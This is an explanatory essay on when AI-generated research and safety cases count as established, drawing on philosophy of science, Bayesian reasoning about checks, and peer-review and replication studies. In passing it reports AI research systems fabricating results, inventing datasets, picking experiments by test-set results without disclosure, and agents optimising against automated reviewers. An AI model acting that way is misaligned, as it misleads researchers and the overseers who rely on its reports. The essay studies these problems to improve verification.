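# When research findings and safety cases produced by AI systems count as established

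## What it means for a claim to be established

A claim is established when it has survived scrutiny by people or methods independent of its author. Others may then rightly build on it, though it stays open to correction. Until recently, people did the research and nearly all of the criticism. AI systems now do some of both, writing mathematical proofs, running experiments, drafting papers and reviewing drafts. Some of this work informs decisions about AI itself. For example, a company that wants to release a new model may set out a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. AI systems can supply some of the experiments and reasoning in that case.

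How much scrutiny a claim needs depends on the consequences of a mistake. If physicists accept a wrong measurement, other physicists will probably find and correct the error later, but a developer who accepts a wrong safety case may not discover the error until the system has caused harm.

### Five events that people confuse

Suppose an AI agent (a language model that can run code and use other software on its own) writes a report claiming that an extra training step halves the rate at which a chatbot makes up citations.

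- The agent produces the claim. All that exists so far is a document with a table in it, and the agent may never have run the experiment.
- The claim passes a check. A script recomputes the table from the saved logs and the numbers match. The claim is now "checked", meaning that it passed one specified test. No person has read the report.
- Someone vouches for it. A team leader goes through the report and the logs and puts her name to the result. "Validated" means this much and no more: a competent person or body has examined the evidence and stands behind the claim. The rest of the field may take no notice.
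- A community accepts it. Forty teams add the step to their training and cite the report. All forty rely on the same single run, and nobody has noticed that some of the test questions had leaked into the training data.
- The claim becomes established, or a corrected version of it does. Two unconnected groups write new questions, repeat the training and find a reduction of a fifth, where the report had a half. Other groups attack the smaller figure and it holds up. People may now build on it, and a later result could still overturn it.

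A claim can be accepted without being established. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without supporting evidence. Physicists abandoned it only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Whole fields have also refused to adopt well-supported ideas.

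### Why logic and data are not enough

Whether a claim is established depends on more than logic and evidence. A proof can be valid even if no one has read it, but people have to find out whether it is valid, and no one can do that for everything they rely on.

In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Merton (1942) described the goal of science as the extension of "certified knowledge" and named four norms that serve it. One of them, organised scepticism, is the practice of suspending judgement while examining a belief by empirical and logical criteria. Merton treated it as a duty of the institution as well as a rule of method, so scrutiny does not depend on whether a particular scientist is inclined to doubt. He similarly attributed the apparent rarity of scientific fraud to "rigorous policing" by fellow experts who can test results, because he saw no satisfactory evidence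 that scientists are unusually honest.

Merton's norm of universalism applies easily to an AI author. It holds claims to the same impersonal criteria "whatever their source", so reviewers should not reject a language model's proof because a machine wrote it, or skip checking it because a famous laboratory built the model. Disinterestedness is harder to apply. On Merton's account, scientists behave disinterestedly largely because their peers can punish them if they don't. A language model has no career to lose, so the sanctions have to fall on the people who run it. An AI critic can examine every paper in a pile, which no human sceptic will do, but its scepticism is organised in Merton's sense only where somebody has to act on its objections.

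The policing Merton describes depends on experts testing one another's results. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) points out that they seldom do. Most of the time, a person B believes a proposition because B has good reasons to believe that another person, A, has good reasons to believe it. B may be unable to carry out A's inquiry, judge A's evidence, or even understand it. Hardwig argues that B's belief is still rational, because someone who relied only on their own inquiry would hold crude and untested beliefs. But B's reasons add nothing to the case for the proposition. And the chain of reliance is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence, and asking a second expert about the first just makes the chain longer.

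Scientists depend on one another in this way. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. One of five groups then spent about 60 more on a third of the analysis. The result was based on 47 recorded events. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was obtained. Hardwig leaves readers to decide whether a person can know something without having the evidence for it or whether only the community as a whole knows it.

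Other philosophers have since qualified this position. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, agrees that experts depend on one another but rejects Hardwig's claim to believe many things for which he has no evidence, because he thinks it leads to paradox. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, argues that the ideal of weighing the evidence for oneself still suits people who serve as experts, whether or not it suits laypeople. This matters particularly for AI review, because an expert who passes on a language model's verdict without examining it lengthens Hardwig's chain without adding any scrutiny.

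An AI author creates a problem at the end of that chain. Presumably at least one of the 99 physicists can explain any given number, but when an AI agent designs an experiment, runs it and writes it up, there may be no such person. One response is to count the AI system as an expert. Hardwig's notion of expertise, which rests on sustained and relevant inquiry, does not obviously rule that out, but B then needs good reasons to believe that the inquiry took place. Nobody can take this for granted with current systems. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of developments through June 2026, reports that even frontier models still fabricate results under pressure. The other response is to treat the system as an instrument, like a telescope. The person at the end of the chain then needs evidence about how often the instrument errs, and measured error rates take the place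 of a human expert's credentials. This second response looks more workable for now.

### What a community of critics has to be like

Hardwig explains when relying on others is rational, but he says less about what they must do to deserve it. The philosopher Longino's 1996 essay *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, which builds on her 1990 book *Science as Social Knowledge*, starts from a gap between data and theory. Data may consist of correlations while the hypothesis is about causes, and only background assumptions connect the two. People with different assumptions can therefore take the same data to support different hypotheses. Since people rarely notice their own assumptions, critics with another point of view have to point them out. Longino gives four conditions under which such criticism can turn a community's agreement into knowledge. These conditions apply to communities,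 so an AI system has to be assessed on whether it can play its part in one.

1. There must be publicly recognised forums for criticising evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning. An AI system can take part as author or critic wherever a forum admits it. This is probably the easiest condition to meet, as long as the forum can cope with the volume.
2. There must be uptake: beliefs have to change in response to criticism. An AI author can certainly revise a draft. Kong and colleagues describe a system called ARIS that overnight ran more than 20 experiments, cut unsupported claims and raised its draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5. Raising a score is a thin kind of uptake, though. The same survey warns that author responses to reviewers can promise revisions that never follow, and a correction to one draft need not carry over to the next paper unless someone makes sure that it does.
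3. There must be public standards by which anyone can judge a theory or a practice. Longino allows people outside the community to apply them, which leaves room for an AI critic working from a stated list of requirements. The standards must themselves be open to criticism, and it is less clear that an AI critic trained to apply them would notice when they are wrong.
4. There must be equality of intellectual authority, so that agreement does not come from power or from shutting out dissent. Longino does not mean that everyone deserves an equal say on every matter, whatever their record or training. An AI critic's objection can deserve an answer on its merits. A thousand copies of one model, however, hardly amount to a thousand points of view.

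Longino found a related weakness in her own scheme. In a later restatement, *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, she speaks of "tempered" equality and warns that assumptions shared by every member of a community escape criticism. Good procedures may even reinforce such assumptions by making them appear to have survived scrutiny. She therefore separates narrow justification, where a claim survives criticism from every perspective inside the community, from broad justification, where it also survives criticism from outside. If one model writes a paper and copies of it review the paper, a favourable verdict is justification in the narrow sense within a very small community. The author and its reviewers are liable to correlated errors, which occur together because they share a cause. Human scientists trained in one school have this problem too, but copies of a model have more in common because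 they share the same weights.

Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that Longino's objectivity comes down to agreement about standards that vary with context, and that her case for diversity, which was meant to be about knowledge, ends up being political. The objection has some force, since a community could meet all four conditions and still agree on something false. Longino would presumably reply that her account still relies on data, which she calls the least defeasible grounds for judging a theory. For deciding when to rely on an AI system's claim, it is enough to read Longino modestly, as saying that open criticism from diverse critics removes some errors that data alone would not, and that the claims that survive are still provisional.

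### Who answers for a claim when its author cannot

An AI system cannot lose a job or repay a grant, so somebody else has to answer for what it writes. Kong and colleagues conclude that researchers must keep responsibility for judgement, interpretation, experimental design and overall accountability. That responsibility naturally falls to whoever puts the claim forward, whether the researcher who submits the paper or the developer who presents the safety case. They must be able to provide the evidence to critics who ask for it, and must correct or withdraw the claim if the criticism holds.

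A signature alone does not establish a claim. Many of the physicists Hardwig describes signed for numbers they could not have derived, which was tolerable because a colleague could derive them. An engineer who signs an AI agent's report without opening the logs vouches for the claim but has not validated it.

Safety cases raise a further difficulty, because the developer who answers for the claim also wants to release the product. Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome. He thinks such suspicions matter less between peers, who can test each other's arguments. But outside specialists who cannot see a developer's evidence are in the layperson's position, however skilled they are. This is a large part of the reason for external review, in which people outside the developer assess its safety argument.

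### Kinds of claim and kinds of task

What counts as enough evidence varies with the kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | Content | Evidence it normally needs |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | A statement follows from stated axioms | A proof in which every step holds |
| Empirical finding | Something is true of the world, or of a model, under stated conditions | Data, a method that others can repeat, and a defence of the assumptions linking data to conclusion |
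| Report | Existing findings support a certain summary | Real sources that bear out each statement, and a fair account of contrary findings |
| Safety case | A system is safe enough to use in a stated setting | Proofs or findings as above, plus reasons to think that test results carry over to real use and that the pieces of evidence do not all rest on one assumption |

The lower rows are harder to verify, roughly because more of the work is judgement. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe this using the alignment researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Success on a crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, can be verified, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree, for example about what a research paper's result implies.

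Bowkis and colleagues add the hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, on which human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a set of honesty tests reveals about whether an advanced model is scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Nobody can safely give such a model the chance to do serious harm to see what it does, so researchers measure substitutes and must then judge how relevant they are.

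Work ranges from crisp to fuzzy, and work that appears crisp often has fuzzy parts. When an agent automatically probes a model for bad behaviour, the counts it produces look crisp, but a person or an AI system still had to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

Science has long coped with poor individual judgement because later work tends to expose earlier mistakes. According to Bowkis and colleagues, this works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. They argue that it fails for overall safety assessments, by which they mean any summary judgement of how likely a model is to be safe, such as a safety case, a risk report or one expert's estimate. An over-optimistic assessment can lead to the deployment of a dangerous model before anyone catches the error. They also argue that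 reviewers will find errors in AI-made safety research harder to spot than human ones. An established claim is supposed to stay open to correction, but correcting a safety case may do little good once the system is running, so more of the scrutiny has to come before the case is accepted.

### Cheap to produce, expensive to verify

AI systems now produce research faster than anyone can verify it. Kong and colleagues cite one system, The AI Scientist, that generated complete papers for roughly $15 each, and another, FARS, that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. If one careful review took five hours (an invented figure), reviewing each FARS paper once would take 500 hours, or twelve and a half working weeks, compared with the nine and a half days FARS took to produce them.

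Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, gives a detailed analysis of this imbalance. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise, labour and time, and the expense itself worked as a rough filter. Journals and reviewers came to depend on that filter without having designed it. In Ma's account, filtering is sustainable only while the cost of verifying one paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within what the community can afford:

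*v* × *N* ≤ *C*

Here *v* is the effort needed to verify one paper, *N* the number of papers and *C* the community's total capacity. AI increases *N* but has not reduced *v* enough to compensate. There are already signs of strain. Ma cites a finding that AI had generated 21% of the manuscript reviews for a major AI conference. In October 2025, the computer-science section of the preprint server arXiv began requiring survey articles to pass peer review (assessment by other specialists in the field) before posting. Merton called spurious claims in science "negligible and ineffective", but the policing he described depended on experts having time to do it.

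Ma focuses on validity, meaning whether the evidence and reasoning support the claim, and sets aside novelty and significance. An author has something like a graph in mind, with claims resting on evidence and assumptions, and flattens it into prose. Every reader who wants to verify the paper then has to rebuild the graph, though the author could have recorded it once.

Ma doubts that better AI would solve the problem by itself, for two reasons. Paper mills and careless authors can keep using cheap, unreliable systems even when better ones exist. And a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, while a better verifier still has to check them one at a time. Both reasons seem to depend on verification staying expensive or unreliable. If a trustworthy automated check cost a few dollars per paper, journals could run it on every submission, including those from paper mills. Ma's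 evidence that automated checks are weak comes largely from studies from 2024 and 2025, which tested models older than today's, so it is stronger evidence that an imbalance between generation and verification exists than that it will last.

Ma's remedy is to publish a "blueprint" alongside each paper. This is a graph whose nodes include claims, evidence and assumptions, and whose links record what supports or contradicts what. A reviewer can check one claim by looking only at its support, and can attach an objection at that point in the graph. The author must then answer the objection or downgrade the claim. Software flags structural faults, such as circular support or a claim marked "supported" with nothing supporting it.

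Blueprints are modelled on a planning tool for Lean, a proof assistant (software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms by fixed rules). Mathematicians used the tool to divide the formalisation of a long proof, its translation into Lean's language, among many contributors, including people who did not understand the whole proof. As Ma acknowledges, the two differ in an important way. Lean checks whether a step is proved, whereas "supported" in a blueprint is the author's own assertion, which others may contest, so the label means only that someone vouches for the claim.

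Ma has built a working prototype but treats the idea that blueprints save reviewers time as a hypothesis to be tested. An author can hide the hard part of an argument inside one large node, and a cheat can generate a plausible blueprint as easily as a plausible paper. Ma also expects AI agents to do much of the work of drawing up the graphs. That would make blueprints easier to adopt but also easy to produce, so they could not restore the filter that the effort of writing a paper once provided. Any gain would have to come from faster checking, which Ma proposes to measure by comparing how many errors reviewers find in papers and in the corresponding blueprints.

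## How much a passed check should raise confidence

Ma proposes counting the errors reviewers find, but someone who reads that a claim has passed review needs to know how likely the claim is to be right. That depends on how well the reviewers catch errors, how often the claim's source is right, and what happened to the claim before anyone submitted it.

### The calculation

Three quantities matter:

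- *p* is the prior probability that the claim is right, before the check. The source's record is usually the best guide. If about half of an agent's earlier claims of the same kind held up, *p* is about 0.5.
- *d* is the chance that the check rejects a wrong claim. This is its catch rate.
- *f* is the chance that the check rejects a right claim, which is a false alarm.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *d* is 0.7 and *f* is 0.2, and that an agent which is right half the time submits 1,000 claims. The check passes 400 of the 500 right claims and 150 of the 500 wrong ones. So 550 claims pass, and 400 of those are right, which is a share of about 0.73. In general:

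P(right, given a pass) = *p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]

The numerator is the share of all claims that are right and pass the check. The denominator is the share of all claims that pass, whether right or wrong.

If the same check is applied to 1,000 claims from an agent that is right only a tenth of the time, it passes 80 of the 100 right claims and 270 of the 900 wrong ones. The probability that a passed claim is right therefore rises only from 0.1 to about 0.23, so the claim is still probably wrong.

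The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. A pass multiplies the odds by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*), which is about 2.7 for the illustrative check. *Odds Law* (2026) treats this ratio as the most that one check can raise the odds, however the author produced the claim, if the check's errors are independent of the author's. A second check of the same quality multiplies the odds again, but only if it doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the first.

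Raising *d* offers the most room for improvement. Removing every false alarm from the illustrative check would raise confidence only from 0.73 to 0.77, while raising *d* to 0.9 would bring it to 0.89. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, make this point with pictures that software reconstructs from brain activity. Suppose judges find 95% of genuine reconstructions realistic and 90% of spurious ones. Their approval multiplies the odds that a reconstruction is genuine by only 1.06. If the test is to pick the true image out of 100 candidates, a genuine reconstruction might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time, so a success multiplies the odds by 90. These figures are also assumed, but they show that a convincing appearance is weak evidence when wrong results look convincing too.

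The calculation is standard in medical screening. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applied it to science, with statistical significance as the check. In its example, researchers test 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, and about ten of the links are real. If a study finds 60% of the real links and wrongly reports 5% of the others, the probability that any one reported link is real rises twelvefold, but only from 1 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) showed that replication raises the probability further. It also cited a survey of 166 gene associations studied three or more times, only six of which replicated consistently.

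Critics have mostly disputed what Ioannidis put into the formula. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a reply also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, called his proof partly circular because his model assumes that no study can provide more than modest evidence. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) points out that the framework treats every hypothesis as simply true or false, which is a real limitation for claims about size. If an agent reports that made-up citations fell by half when they actually fell by a fifth, its claim is neither simply right nor simply wrong. The formula can still be applied if someone first defines what counts as right, for example an estimate within ten percentage points of the true reduction.

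### Undisclosed attempts

The figures so far assume one attempt per claim. Suppose instead that an agent makes ten independent attempts to support the same wrong claim, perhaps with different data subsets or random seeds. The illustrative check rejects all ten with probability 0.7^10, or about 0.03, so the chance that at least one passes is about 0.97. A right claim is also almost certain to pass at least once in ten attempts, so a pass is very weak evidence that the claim is right. A reader who sees only the successful attempt will put the probability that the claim is right at 0.73, when it should be about 0.51.

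Kamitani and Shirakawa give the general formula. If one attempt at a wrong claim passes with probability γ (which is 1 − *d*), the chance that at least one of *m* independent attempts passes is 1 − (1 − γ)^*m*. A stricter check only raises the number of attempts needed to get a wrong claim through. If 1% of wrong attempts pass, 69 attempts give an even chance that at least one will. Those 69 attempts would cost about $1,000 at the $15 a paper that Kong and colleagues cite for The AI Scientist.

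Human researchers have always been able to run many analyses and report the best. Ioannidis gives a formula for the case where several teams test the same link and one reports a positive result. With ten teams in the schizophrenia example, the gain falls from twelvefold to about 2.5-fold by his formula, though his paper prints 1.5. AI systems make it much easier to run many analyses, and they may select the best results without anyone having decided to. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two open-source systems that automate research from idea to paper. Both systems chose which experiments to report using an internal scoring step that had access to results on the test data, and both favoured experiments that did well on that data even when their training or validation results were weak. A person who submits a paper produced this way could honestly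 believe that only one experiment was run.

Some kinds of repetition don't do this damage. If the ten attempts are ten different claims, each with its own even chance of being right, one that passes is still right with probability 0.73. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the equivalent result for language models that generate many candidate answers to a problem and submit one that a check accepts. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that one passes, but it cannot raise the share of right answers above a limit set by *p*, *d* and *f*. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had earlier shown that an imperfect check limits accuracy however many times a model retries.

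Practice falls between these two cases, because some questions are beyond a given model. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, almost never solved 44 of 128 mathematics problems. On problems like those, nearly every answer that passes is wrong, so retrying until one passes mostly adds errors to the accepted answers. The number of attempts also matters when judging the system. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to blind review and report only the acceptances.

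### Optimisation against the check

Optimising against a check makes it worse at judging that author's work, whereas hidden repeated attempts only give wrong claims more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a developer trains an agent to get high scores from an automated reviewer, or lets it revise a draft until the reviewer approves. The agent can raise its score by being right more often or by making the kinds of wrong claims that the reviewer misses. If *d* falls from 0.7 to 0.3 as a result, a pass should raise confidence in a claim from a source that is right half the time to only about 0.53, instead of 0.73.

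The training may also make the agent more accurate. But for the value of a pass to return to 0.73, the agent would have to be right 70% of the time before the check, up from 50%. It is hard to judge from outside how much accuracy has improved. When ARIS revised its own draft overnight, some of the rise in its score presumably came from better evidence and some may have come from writing what the scorer liked, but the score does not show how much came from each.

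Catch rates can also differ between authors when nobody has trained against the check. Iyengar compared how often wrong programs from 17 models passed the original tests of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using a larger set of tests to decide which programs were wrong. The rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. If right programs always pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a program is right by about 67 for Vicuna-7B but only by about 3 for GPT-4o. A program from GPT-4o that passes may still be more likely to be right, because GPT-4o is right far more often, but then most of the confidence comes from the model's record and little from the tests. These models are old, but it will probably remain true that a catch rate measured on one author may not hold for another.

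The table shows how each problem affects the illustrative check. For comparison, the last row adds a second check with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of the first's.

| Situation (all figures illustrative) | Chance that a wrong claim passes | Probability right after a pass, source right half the time | Probability right after a pass, source right a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
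| One attempt, one check | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Best of ten undisclosed attempts at the same claim | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Author optimised against the check | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| One attempt, two independent checks | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.44 |

Selection and leakage need different remedies. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that researchers can deal with selection by committing to an analysis in advance and correcting for the number of analyses they tried. When information about the test has leaked into the work, only independent verification helps. Optimisation against a checker seems to need the same remedy as leakage, because knowing that an agent revised its draft forty times doesn't restore the reviewer's catch rate, but a check the agent has never encountered might.

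### What a user needs besides the verdict

A person who wants to rely on a claim that passed a check needs to know the source's record on similar claims, the number of attempts, the check's false-positive and false-negative rates, and whether anyone trained or selected the source on that check. Few of these appear in a finished paper. Luo and colleagues found that a language model looking for methodological flaws did little better than chance when it had only the paper, and clearly better when it also had the logs and code. A reader can also count attempts from the logs, if they are complete.

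Error rates have to be measured on cases where the truth is known. Iyengar estimates them from a small pilot, in which the check is run on the model's attempts at problems with known answers. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend running the whole procedure, including the rule for choosing what to report, on a case where there is nothing to find. For the agent that claims to reduce made-up citations, this could mean giving it a training step that has no effect and counting how often it still produces a report that passes. That rate would reflect hidden attempts and much of the optimisation, because the agent would retry and polish as it normally does.

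The catch rate also depends on how much of the work the check covers. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, model a reviewer who picks five statements at random from a document and judges each one perfectly. Half the documents are sound, and the other half each contain two false statements. If a document has ten statements, a pass raises the probability that it is sound to 0.82. If it has 80, a pass raises it only to 0.53, because the reviewer will probably miss both errors in an unsound document. To reach 0.9 with 80 statements, the reviewer would have to check 53 of them. An AI author can therefore make a pass less informative, even unintentionally, by writing more true sentences around its mistakes.

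### How sure is sure enough

Even with all this information, the formula gives only a probability and doesn't determine whether to accept the claim. Philosophers call the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that the strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

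Bańka and Chudziak put this into a formula. If accepting a right claim brings a benefit *V* and accepting a wrong one brings a loss *L*, acceptance makes sense only when the probability that the claim is right is at least *L*/(*V* + *L*). At a probability of 0.73, the loss can be at most about 2.7 times the benefit, which may be fine for deciding which experiment to run next. If the loss is 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 0.99. For a claim from a source that is right half the time to reach that threshold after a single check with *f* at 0.2, the check would have to catch more than 99% of wrong claims, or about 99.9% if the source is right a tenth of the time.

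A stricter check lets fewer wrong claims through but also rejects more sound results. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) explains that a given test can reduce false positives only by allowing more false negatives, and vice versa, so reducing both takes a better test. A reviewer who rejects nearly everything will throw out sound results, including some that would have made a system safer.

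Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, objected that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, not accept or reject them, and let others decide what to do. A hypothesis about a batch of polio vaccine doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, so nobody can say how serious a mistake would be until someone chooses a use. Rudner had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that a scientist who announces a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value.

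Douglas's reply seems the more damaging. Researchers risk error long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose a method, decide which data are sound and interpret ambiguous results. People who see only the final probability cannot reweigh those choices. AI-run research probably makes this worse. Luo and colleagues found that both systems they tested sometimes invented datasets or used only part of the data supplied, without mentioning it in the paper.

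Jeffrey's view is still useful for ordinary research claims. The same AI-written finding might justify a follow-up experiment but fall far short of justifying a change in medical treatment, so it helps to publish the error rates and let each user set a threshold. His objection is much weaker against a safety case. He concedes that in industrial quality control the context often makes clear which action is being considered, and a safety case goes further by stating the setting in which people will use the system. The people who decide whether to accept it can therefore estimate how much harm a mistake would do, and they should set the standard of proof before they see the verdict.

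## What human peer review catches and misses

Most published research has passed peer review, but a journal cannot easily measure how many errors its reviewers catch, because it seldom learns which accepted papers are wrong. Researchers have therefore tested peer review by sending the same paper to two committees, planting errors in manuscripts, and repeating published studies to see whether the results recur. These methods measure different faults. Two committees may disagree about a paper that contains no mistake, a reviewer may miss a mistake that leaves the main result intact, and a finding may fail to recur even though nothing in the manuscript looked wrong.

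### What reviewers have to judge

NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest AI conferences, asks its reviewers to judge quality, clarity, significance and originality. Correctness is part of quality, and reviewers consider whether the methods are appropriate and the evidence supports the claims. For papers whose main contribution is theoretical, correctness is the primary criterion. NeurIPS expects reviewers of these papers to examine the core arguments until they are highly confident of the results, but not to verify every line. It says a superbly written paper gives an expert enough information to reproduce the findings, but its reviewing criteria don't require reviewers to try.

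Reviewers seldom have time to do more than read a paper. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools randomised trials at medical journals. In one of these trials, at the British Medical Journal (BMJ), reviewers spent a little under two hours on a paper on average. An acceptance therefore means roughly that a few specialists read the paper and found it sound and interesting enough to publish, while a rejection may mean only that it didn't interest them.

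### Two committees, one paper

In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists. If the other committee had been in charge, about half of the accepted papers would have been different.

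Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference with 882 papers. The two committees disagreed on whether to accept 23.0% of them, compared with the 35.1% expected if both had accepted the same share of papers at random. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (50.6% overall), and a paper rejected by one had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other. Counting near-misses as agreement lowers the disagreement rate to 16.0%. The committees agreed least about which papers were outstanding. They chose 29 and 25 papers for special prominence, with only three in common.

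Much of the disagreement between reviewers comes from differences in taste. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as the sum of a quality that all reviewers perceive, the reviewer's general leniency or harshness, and an opinion particular to that reviewer and paper. After removing leniency, they attributed about half of the remaining variation to personal opinion. Agreement is also low among journal reviewers. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, by Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, cites an average of 0.17, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

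Reviewers can disagree about a paper's merit without either having missed an error. In 2021 the chairs accepted any paper that either committee wanted, unless it had a fatal flaw. They rejected only four papers for that reason, and the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal in two others. Most of the 203 splits therefore seem to have been about how good the paper was rather than whether it was wrong, although both committees may have overlooked flaws. Perfect agreement would not prove much either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by counting the references would agree every time and still choose badly.

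They also compared reviewers' scores with the citations papers received over the following seven years. Among accepted papers, the two had no significant correlation. Among 680 rejected papers that they traced to other outlets, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. However, citations measure influence, and a wrong paper can be influential.

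### Errors planted in manuscripts

Researchers can test what reviewers catch by planting known errors in a paper. Godlee and colleagues (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 returned reports. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method.

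| Test paper | Weaknesses or major errors planted | Mean number found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, paper 1 | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, paper 2 | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, paper 3 | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

Reviewers in the 1998 study varied a lot. According to Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 10% found four or more of the eight weaknesses and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor making reviewers sign their reports changed the number found. Training helped only slightly in the BMJ trial. BMJ reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper spotted this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject the paper.

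These figures probably understate what a journal's whole process catches. One of the BMJ's test reviewers later explained in a letter to Times Higher Education that the paper was so bad that they had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more on request. That reviewer was credited with only three errors, but any editor who read the review would have known to reject the paper. Journals also use several reviewers. If three reviewers each independently had a 29% chance of noticing any given error, together they would find about 64% of the errors. The true figure is presumably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious mistakes.

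So the share of errors found is not the *d* of the earlier formula, the chance that a check rejects a wrong claim. Finding one or two of a paper's nine errors is enough to reject it, but a paper with a single subtle error may well get through. Counting the planted errors that reviewers find also doesn't measure their false-alarm rate. Both experiments are old and come from medicine, so their results may not apply to an AI conference. Still, the planted errors don't seem to have been unnaturally hard to find. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real trial reports in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies. Researchers now also test AI reviewers with planted errors.

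### Findings that fail on new data

A finding can be false without any flaw that a reader could see, for instance because the sample was unrepresentative by chance. Detecting this takes new data. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published psychology studies and got a statistically significant result in the original direction in just over a third of them.

SCORE, a larger project whose results appeared in April 2026, covered several social sciences. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. For 151 claims, or 55.1%, the replication found a significant result in the original pattern. When each paper counts once, the rate is 49.3%. According to the Center for Open Science, which took part in the project, the median effect in the replications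 was less than half as large as in the originals. Dolan (2026), in *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*, notes that success rates were similar in economics, education, business, sociology and political science, so psychology is not unusual.

This doesn't show that half of the claims are false. SCORE repeated only positive results, and some of these will have overestimated the effect by chance, so a second attempt should find smaller effects even where the effect is real. The success rate also depends heavily on the criterion, ranging from 28.6% to 74.8% across the 13 that the project tried. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) shows by simulation that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to settle the question. Combining each pair, with a correction for bias in the original, gave evidence of some effect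 in 59.2% to 81.3% of cases, depending on the method.

Other parts of SCORE reused the original data. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, sampled 600 papers to test whether the same analysis of the same data gives the same result. When the team had to write its own code, it got exactly the published result less than half of the time, according to The New York Times (2026). Another study gave the data behind 100 published claims to independent analysts, who could choose their own methods. UOC, a Catalan university that took part, reports in *In social science research, the same data often leads to different conclusions* that 74% of 504 reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but all the analysts agreed with it in only 34 of the 100 studies.

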